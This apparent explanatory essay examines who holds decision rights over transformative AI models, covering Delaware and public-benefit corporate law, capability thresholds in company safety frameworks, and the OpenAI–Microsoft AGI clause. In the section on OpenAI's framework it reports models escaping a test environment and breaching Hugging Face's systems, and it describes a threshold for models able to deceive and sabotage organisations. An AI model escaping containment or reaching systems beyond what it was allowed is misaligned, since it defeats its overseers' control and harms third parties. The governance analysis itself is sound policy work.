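# Who decides about an AI model once it is judged transformative

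## What it means to hold the decision over a model

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and each must decide what to do with a model once it exists. Usually this is an ordinary business decision about price, product and launch date. When a company concludes that a model could reorganise the economy or help someone kill a great many people, the decision is no longer an ordinary one, because people outside the company would suffer much of the harm from a bad choice. Whoever is in charge under the company's charter, contracts and habits still makes that choice.

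Transformative AI means AI whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions; OpenAI's is autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that only designed drugs and materials might be transformative without being AGI. An AGI might also change little for years if it cost more to run than the workers it could replace. Nobody can observe effects on the scale of an industrial revolution before a model is in use, so a company that calls an unreleased model transformative is making a forecast.

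Control over such a model consists of separate decisions, which different people can make. The company can continue training the model, which usually makes it more capable. It can use the model internally, to write code or run experiments, without any outsider knowing. It can release the model to the public or to chosen customers while keeping it on computers the company controls. It can license or transfer the weights, the file of numbers that training produces; anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it. It can give a government access, for testing or for use. It can pause any of these activities or delete the model. A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, veto or reverse one of these choices.

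Some of these choices are much easier to reverse than others. A company can cut off a customer in minutes, though it cannot undo what the customer has already done. It has no practical way to recall a file that someone else has copied, and deletion is final once the last copy is gone.

### The default in a Delaware company

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines by default who makes their decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove them, with or without cause. The board picks the chief executive and the other senior officers, unless the bylaws specify another method. Those officers hire everyone else and make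 the daily decisions.

Shareholders decide very little directly. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own summary of its corporate law, some major transactions need the consent of both shareholders and the board, but business decisions belong to the board. Releasing a model is a business decision. Shareholders might have to approve an outright sale of a model's weights if the model were substantially everything the company owned, but they almost certainly would not have to approve an ordinary licence.

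Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present can pass a motion, so three votes can be enough on a board of seven. The board may also delegate most of its power over the business to a committee, which may consist of one director. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report to them, and they do not have to test anything themselves.

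The company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, can override all of this. It can move powers from the board to someone else and give some directors more votes than others. It can also let the holders of one class of shares elect particular directors, whom only those holders can then remove without cause. Much of the special governance structure at AI companies is based on these permissions.

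### What a public benefit corporation changes

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only as far as doing so serves the shareholders' financial interests. A director who thought a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would have to argue that selling it would hurt shareholders through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

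Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a form Delaware has offered since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A board could cite that purpose to justify holding a dangerous model back, or to justify releasing it if the directors believed that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

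The public cannot enforce the company's purpose. Directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company's stated benefit, or its conduct, affects them. Only shareholders can sue over the balance directors strike, and they need to hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The dollar threshold matters a great deal for AI companies because of their size. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two per cent of that would be about $30 billion, but almost any investment fund could hold a $2 million stake, which is about one part in 750,000.

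A lawsuit over this duty is harder to win than to bring. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by striking the balance badly, so a company can shield them from paying damages. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

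Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes a private company that needed money and raised it from two existing investors, whose combined stake could grow from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even then, applied the statutory protection and dismissed the claims. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed and disinterested board should have significant protection and flexibility. Their law firm advises Anthropic, but their reading fits the statute. The plaintiffs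 were complaining about shareholders' money, so the case did not test a claim that directors had sacrificed the public purpose for profit.

So the form permits restraint but does little to compel it. Anthropic said much the same in 2023, noting that the form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

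### Proposing, approving, carrying out, monitoring

Corporate law determines who may decide, but economists have more to offer on how a company makes and carries out a decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. When a company releases a model, a product team might propose a date, the chief executive might approve it, and engineers might put the model on the servers, while a safety team watches for misuse and reports back.

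Fama and Jensen called proposing and carrying out decisions "decision management", and approving and monitoring them "decision control". They argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive by giving management and control to different people. Auditors follow the same principle when they recommend that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record payments. In a company, the board keeps the power to approve and monitor major initiatives and to hire and fire senior managers.

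Fama and Jensen accepted that in a small firm where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, the same people can both manage and control, provided that they also own the firm and so pay for their own mistakes. This does not work for a dangerous model, because a founder who owned every share could lose only a personal fortune, while a pandemic or a crippled power grid would do far more harm to strangers. Fama and Jensen built their theory around investors' losses, and the case for a separate approver looks even stronger when the losses fall on people who never invested.

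### Residual control

No charter or contract can list every choice a new model will raise. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights, and Grossman and Hart come close to defining ownership that way. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't cover. The owner of the printing press decides whether it happens and can charge accordingly.

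A cloud-computing company could be in the same position as the publisher. Its contract lets it sell access to a laboratory's models. A new model turns out to be able to run whole research projects, and the contract has no term on whether the cloud company may use it for its own research. If the laboratory owns the weights and has not granted that right, the laboratory decides and the cloud company has to bargain. Grossman and Hart assumed that both sides see the same facts and can renegotiate without cost once the situation is clear, which is a poor fit when only the laboratory has seen the test results.

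### Formal and real authority

Having the right to decide is also different from deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They observed that shareholders have limited control over boards, top executives may dominate boards, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. They explained that a superior who knows much less than a subordinate, and whose aims are not too different, does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly.

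In their model, the superior learns enough to choose well with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project that suits the superior best. An uninformed superior accepts the recommendation of an informed subordinate, so the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a board has a one-in-ten chance of understanding a set of test results and the research team has a nine-in-ten chance. The team's preference prevails 81% of the time and the board's 10%; in the remaining 9%, neither side knows enough and no project goes ahead. The board's loss depends on how far the two sides' aims agree. If the team's favourite project gives the board, on average, a fraction α of its best outcome B, the board can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, before counting the effort of informing itself. With α at one half, that is about 0.5B, half of what a fully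 informed board would get.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates gain real authority when, among other things, their superiors are overloaded, decisions are urgent, or several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. Aghion and Tirole noted that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. Subordinates may also pass on less information when their aims differ sharply from those of a superior who could overrule them.

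### An invented week

A hypothetical laboratory is an ordinary Delaware corporation with seven directors, widely scattered shareholders and no special arrangement for powerful models. This example ignores any duty to report to a regulator. On Monday, the laboratory's evaluation team finds that a model still in training can do most of the laboratory's own research. The premise is close to a real business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the company's strategy.

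The training run continues through Monday because it will stop only if someone orders it to. On Tuesday some researchers ask to use the model in their projects, and their manager agrees, as managers routinely do with software tools. By the time the chief executive has the full results on Wednesday, the model is already rewriting parts of the code that trains it. On Thursday a large customer and a government agency that have heard rumours ask for access. When the board meets by telephone on Friday, it has a short summary written by people who want to carry on.

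| Decision | Who probably makes it that week | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Head of research, by doing nothing | Chief executive, board |
| Use internally | Research managers | Chief executive, board |
| Release | Chief executive | Board |
| License or transfer weights | Chief executive, probably with the board for a large deal | Board; shareholders only if the deal amounts to selling nearly the whole company |
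| Give a government access | Chief executive, with the company's lawyers | Board |
| Pause | Head of research or chief executive | Board, which can also order a pause itself |
| Delete | Chief executive, or in practice anyone with sufficient access to the files | Board, if it hears in time |

The board formally holds every one of these decisions, and a simple majority could stop them all on Friday. But two have been in effect since the start of the week, and the directors know only what the managers put in the summary. The shareholders know nothing, and although they can replace the directors once they find out, that won't undo what happened during the week. If the laboratory were a public benefit corporation, the directors could more safely give up profit for the public's sake, but the law on that form would not have involved them in the decisions any earlier.

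Companies and governments have several ways to change how decisions about a model are made. Trigger clauses in contracts, charters and laws alter people's rights once a model reaches a stated level of ability, so someone must first judge that it has. Multi-party sign-off requires several parties to approve a decision. Trustee bodies with no financial stake can choose directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and a nonprofit foundation holds power over OpenAI. A golden share gives its holder, which can be a government, a veto over listed decisions. A government can also require its own consent by law. Supervoting stock lets founders keep control of a company while owning a minority of it.

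Three tests apply to each mechanism. The first is whether the people who hold it can stop a decision, or can only object and punish afterwards. The second is whether the people it restrains can remove it, for example by amending a charter or replacing the trustees. The third is whether the people who hold it learn enough, early enough to act, from someone other than the person who wants their approval. The invented board could have stopped any decision, and the managers had no power to dismiss it. But the board knew too little, so the managers stayed in charge until Friday.

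## Who judges that a model has crossed the threshold

In the hypothetical laboratory, the board heard about the new model only because an evaluation team thought its results were worth reporting. Every special rule for powerful models depends on someone making a judgment like that. A contract may transfer rights from one company to another when AGI arrives, and a safety policy may require tighter security once a model can help build a weapon, but neither provision takes effect until someone says the condition has been met.

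Insurers have faced this problem with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a rare disaster. Early bonds had vague terms. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bonds covered after a 2008 hurricane. Later bonds used triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place, but a storm can wreck a city without producing high winds at that place. This problem is worse for AI, because the quantities that are easy to measure are only loosely related to danger, and the people best placed to judge danger directly usually work for the developer.

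### Five kinds of test

The simplest test is a declaration by the developer. It is easy to make and can draw on everything the developer knows, but it is only as reliable as the definition it uses. Reuters points out that OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, what many jobs are worth, or how to measure any of this before people use the system. Two executives could therefore apply the definition honestly and disagree by years about when a system met it.

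Capability evaluations give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or planning a laboratory procedure, and score how far it gets. They come closest to measuring the abilities people worry about, but careless testing produces a low score. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A contract with a 90% threshold would therefore have been triggered only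 by the second result.

A financial measure is much easier to check, since auditors already count revenue and profit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested an economic measure, 10% annual growth in the world economy. But revenue lags behind what a model can do, and a model that a company uses only internally earns nothing directly, however dangerous it is. A company can also often move revenue from one quarter to the next.

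Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the only one of these quantities that a developer knows before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A common estimate of training compute is six times the model's number of parameters times the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but far below the Californian one. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models over time. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two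 years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Outsiders can also judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. In late 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any OpenAI claim to have reached AGI. Under a June 2026 US executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), developers choose whether to submit a model for review, and the order creates no power to block a model.

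| Test | Can outsiders check the result? | How someone could game it | Does it track what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | They hear the verdict, often without the reasons | Declare early or late, as suits | Only as well as the definition does |
| Capability scores | Partly, if the developer publishes them | Test weakly, or pick convenient tests | Best of the five on ability, weaker on real-world effects |
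| Financial measure | Yes, from audited accounts | Shift or reclassify revenue | Late, and blind to unsold models |
| Training compute | Roughly, by estimate | Undercount, or split up the training | Loosely, and less each year |
| Outsiders' finding | Yes, if they may publish | Restrict access, or choose a friendly judge | As well as their access allows |

### The thresholds in company frameworks

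Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Nearly all these frameworks rely on capability evaluations whose scores the developer interprets.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a team with millions of dollars, trying to make a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19, could use it in place of a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. The third threshold covers models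 with enough access and ability to deceive to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider a model past it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is probably the reason.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a model has crossed the threshold. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards.

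The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence, and the chief executive or a delegate makes management's final decision. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since its models escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, The Next Web notes that OpenAI's own classification is still the binding one.

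Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches one of the research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests to give itself time to prepare. Here too, internal governance bodies judge whether a model has reached a level.

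### A threshold that moved

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold several times as its models have approached it. The company added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two, but conceded that such rulings required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions had committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The February version separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises that companies would break. Under the new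 policy, a finding that a model has crossed the threshold obliges Anthropic to do less than it once did.

The new research threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in the models' overall capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81, and doubling researchers' output might not get close to that.

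On 8 July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again, so that a model crosses it only if the overall pace of progress rises. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools have brought it back to where it was. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace is not that. The reasoning is sensible, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the definition and also decide whether a model meets it. The board has to approve the changes after consulting the Trust.

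Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold soon became a close call. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of the company's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

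Even a good outside estimate could not settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR reviewed the risk report as part of a wider 11-week study, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic's threshold also concerns capabilities in general, not only well-defined tasks. METR therefore did not prove Anthropic wrong, but readers of the public report could not have known how close to the threshold the company thought it was.

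### Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Some outlets took this as a corporate announcement, including the news aggregator Kagi News (2026), which reported that OpenAI had said the model crossed the AGI threshold.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the AGI statement to the company in its headline, but the article reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide for themselves. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. A president can bind a company in many ways, but Brockman gave a personal opinion and left others free to disagree, so his statement was not a finding by the company.

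Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for a test of whether a system can create something its designers cannot explain. It also included a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

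The scores vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which test how well agents work with software. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns that even a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove AGI. The society also distinguished Astra's abilities from those of OpenAI's other systems. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model proposed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and checked it. A clause about "a system" reaching AGI would have to specify which of the two counts.

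None of this measures most economically valuable work, so the comparison cannot show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition. The society seems right to conclude that no generally accepted test exists.

OpenAI did make one formal finding about Astra, classifying it as Critical for cybersecurity. It was the first model to reach that level, because it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reports that the company had slowed the release for more safety testing once it saw this possibility, and that it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. People can dispute that classification too, but it came with a definition and changed what OpenAI did.

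### Whether Mythos 5.2 could help design a new weapon

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged it to be below CB-2, the higher biology threshold. Anthropic had been growing less confident in such judgments. It called its placement of Mythos 5 below the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it placed Mythos 5.1 there "with some uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 as well, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

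For Mythos 5.2 the company again asked people to attempt difficult projects with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another involving rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are opinions, and a comparison group working without the model would have been better evidence, but they suggest that the model saved a lot of time.

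The evidence that the model fell short of CB-2 concerned its judgment. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. CB-2 is about replacing a rare expert, so a fast assistant with poor judgment could reasonably fall short of it.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but doubts its method. Anthropic did not say what result would have changed its mind, and he describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He also expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, producing a sudden jump in capability, and is not convinced this kind of testing would catch it in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case rested on exercises with human participants.

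Fixing a number in advance would address part of this complaint. Anthropic used to specify its evaluations beforehand but dropped the practice in October 2024, partly because its best tests changed too often. The change lets its experts use better evidence, but makes it hard for anyone to show that the experts should have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic has made the judgment matter less by restricting models before it judges that they have crossed the threshold. It launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, although it had placed the model below CB-2. Fable 5.2 also has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. If the November judgment was wrong, these precautions would prevent some of the harm, but not misuse by an approved customer or by someone who stole the weights.

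### False alarms and misses

Any test near a threshold misses some dangerous models and wrongly flags some safe ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose that 1,000 models take a test and 50 of them are dangerous. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, it catches 40, misses 10, and raises 95 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. If the testers flag models more readily, so that they catch 96% of the dangerous ones but also flag 30% of the safe ones, the misses fall to 2 and the false alarms rise to 285.

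Whether the lower bar is worth adopting depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a false alarm delays the developer, at a loss of one unit, and a miss causes the world 200 units of loss, of which the developer bears 10 through lawsuits and lost customers. The lower bar adds 190 false alarms and prevents 8 misses. The developer would lose 190 units to avoid losing 80, so it would sensibly refuse the lower bar even if it read every result correctly and reported it honestly. Society as a whole would benefit from the lower bar, because it would lose 190 units to avoid losing 1,600.

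When a company reuses a test on more capable models, a pass also becomes less reassuring, because more of the models are dangerous. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, about 1% of the original test's all-clears are wrong. If 500 are dangerous, the same test misses 100 and correctly clears 450, so about 18% of its all-clears are wrong.

### Should the developer be the judge?

The argument for taking the decision away from the developer has five premises:

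1. A finding that a model has crossed a safety threshold costs the developer time, money or freedom.
2. Near the threshold, honest people can read the evidence either way.
3. People with a stake in a doubtful question tend to answer it in their own favour.
4. Outsiders bear most of the harm if the developer wrongly clears a model.
5. Someone without that stake could judge well enough.

If all five are true, someone else should judge.

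The first premise holds for safety thresholds, but the opposite can be true for AGI. Under the late-2025 agreement, according to Reuters, OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, a payment that would largely end if AGI arrived. A company in that position has a reason to declare AGI too early. The argument still holds because the developer has a stake in both cases, but whether it is likely to declare too early or too late depends on what the declaration triggers.

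Anthropic's 1.97 figure and its judgments about biology support the second premise, and the fourth is hard to deny for a pandemic. The third is plausible in general, but these cases are poor evidence for it, because Anthropic reported its own growing doubts about biology, and even Mowshowitz, who objects to its ruling on automated research, thinks most of its threshold decisions are good.

Defenders of the developer's role dispute the fifth premise because only the developer has the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who understand them. When METR checked Mythos 5.2 before release, for example, it worked unpaid, with access to the model through an ordinary programming interface and some information from Anthropic (METR 2026). Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. An outsider in that position resembles Aghion and Tirole's uninformed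 superior, who has little choice but to accept what the subordinate recommends.

But the developer controls that access and can grant more of it. For its longer study, METR saw internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and reached its own view on a question that Anthropic had found hard. But it could not show the public why. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. So the reply shows that an outside judge needs deep access, but not that the developer must be the judge.

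Lack of time is a harder problem. METR's study took 11 weeks, but only 48 days passed between Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 and its announcement of Mythos 5.2. An outside judge would have to work inside the company continuously, or the company would have to wait for the judge to finish.

Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but its current policy does not give them that power. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one, though it may keep that review private. Otherwise, a review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, but by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision.

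## Contract and charter clauses triggered by capability

A trigger clause can transfer rights from one party to another, or create a duty, once someone has judged that a model has crossed a threshold. Loans work similarly. A borrower runs the business while making the payments, but after a default the creditors may be able to take it over or force a sale.

### Control that depends on a signal

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, worked out when it makes sense for control to shift this way. Their model has an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as seeing the project finished. As in Grossman and Hart's theory, the contract can't cover everything, so it has to specify who makes the decisions it leaves open.

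In a hypothetical example, a founder needs 8 units of money from an investor. A year later, the project is equally likely to be going well or badly, and someone must decide whether to continue or sell it. The investor receives all the money, and the founder gets a personal benefit only if the project continues.

| | Continue | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| Going well | 10 to the investor, 6 to the founder | 11 to the investor |
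| Going badly | 1 to the investor, 3 to the founder | 8 to the investor |

The founder and investor together do best by continuing a project that is going well (16 against 11) and selling one that is going badly (8 against 4). An investor who always decides will sell every time. When a project that is going well is sold, the investor gains 1 unit and the founder loses 6, but the founder has no money to pay the investor to continue.

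Giving the founder permanent control fails for a different reason. When the project is going badly, the founder can demand payment for agreeing to sell, and a founder who bargains hard will leave the investor with only the 1 unit that continuing would have brought. The investor then expects (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 units, less than the 8 the project needs, and refuses to invest. But if the founder decides when things go well and the investor decides when they go badly, the investor expects (10 + 8)/2 = 9 units and invests. This arrangement also leads to the better decision in both cases.

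A contract can't depend on whether things are "going well", because a judge couldn't check that. It has to depend on a signal, such as earnings, that a judge can check and that usually matches the truth. If the signal is right with probability p, the investor expects ½[10p + 11(1 − p) + 8p + 1(1 − p)], which is 6 + 3p. The investor therefore needs a signal that is right at least two times in three. In a later model by Yerramilli, a manager and an investor can likewise base contracts on a performance measure that a court can verify but that matches the firm's true state only imperfectly. Venture capital contracts often give the investor full control if earnings are poor and return control to the entrepreneur as earnings improve.

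Shifting control helps when each side would sometimes choose badly, the poorer side can't pay the other to choose differently, and the signal is good enough. Even then, it may not be the best arrangement. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment* shows that Aghion and Bolton's main result holds only if a further condition is met.

Third-party verification of the signal matters most for AI. If only the two parties can see whether the event has happened, whoever stands to lose control will deny it, and a judge can't tell who is right. If the signal is one party's own announcement, control no longer depends on events, and that party can trigger the transfer whenever it benefits from doing so.

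### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

As written, the best-known trigger clause in AI fits the theory well. Microsoft was the wealthy investor, and OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, was the entrepreneur with aims beyond money. Microsoft would have commercial rights to ordinary models, where its interest in selling them did little harm. Once OpenAI built AGI, its mission would take priority over Microsoft's rights. The problem was the signal that would trigger this change, which the two companies spent years renegotiating.

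| Terms | Who could pull the trigger | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence | OpenAI's board | Microsoft had no licence to AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI, when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights ended at AGI |
| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Revenue share, exclusivity and research rights ended; model and product rights lasted through 2032 |
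| April 2026 amendment | Nobody, as far as payments and the main licence are concerned | Nothing: payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 regardless |

The early wording was very loose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, which said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. On a narrow reading, Microsoft could keep selling older models after AGI but had no claim on the AGI itself. Willison describes a harsher version, in which AGI would void all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The difference could have been worth a great deal of money to a company that had built products on the older models.

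OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare that the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board would presumably have used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A judge would have had no agreed way to apply that definition.

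The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

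This is a strange definition of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a financial term. A clause that ended Microsoft's rights once it had received its full return would work like a loan, where the lender's power over the borrower ends at repayment. An auditor could also check whether that condition had been met. But the reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits, which is a forecast. Long before Microsoft had received its share, OpenAI could have argued that a new model would earn $100 billion.

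Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI, and that observers thought it might use this as leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

### The panel, and then a date

According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm in 2025, and it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it failed to finish by the end of the year. Microsoft approved the plan and won several concessions in return.

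Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI could no longer trigger the AGI provisions alone. It would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. In Fama and Jensen's terms, OpenAI kept initiation but gave up ratification. The panel had no stated power to start the process itself, so OpenAI could have prevented a finding by not declaring AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them.

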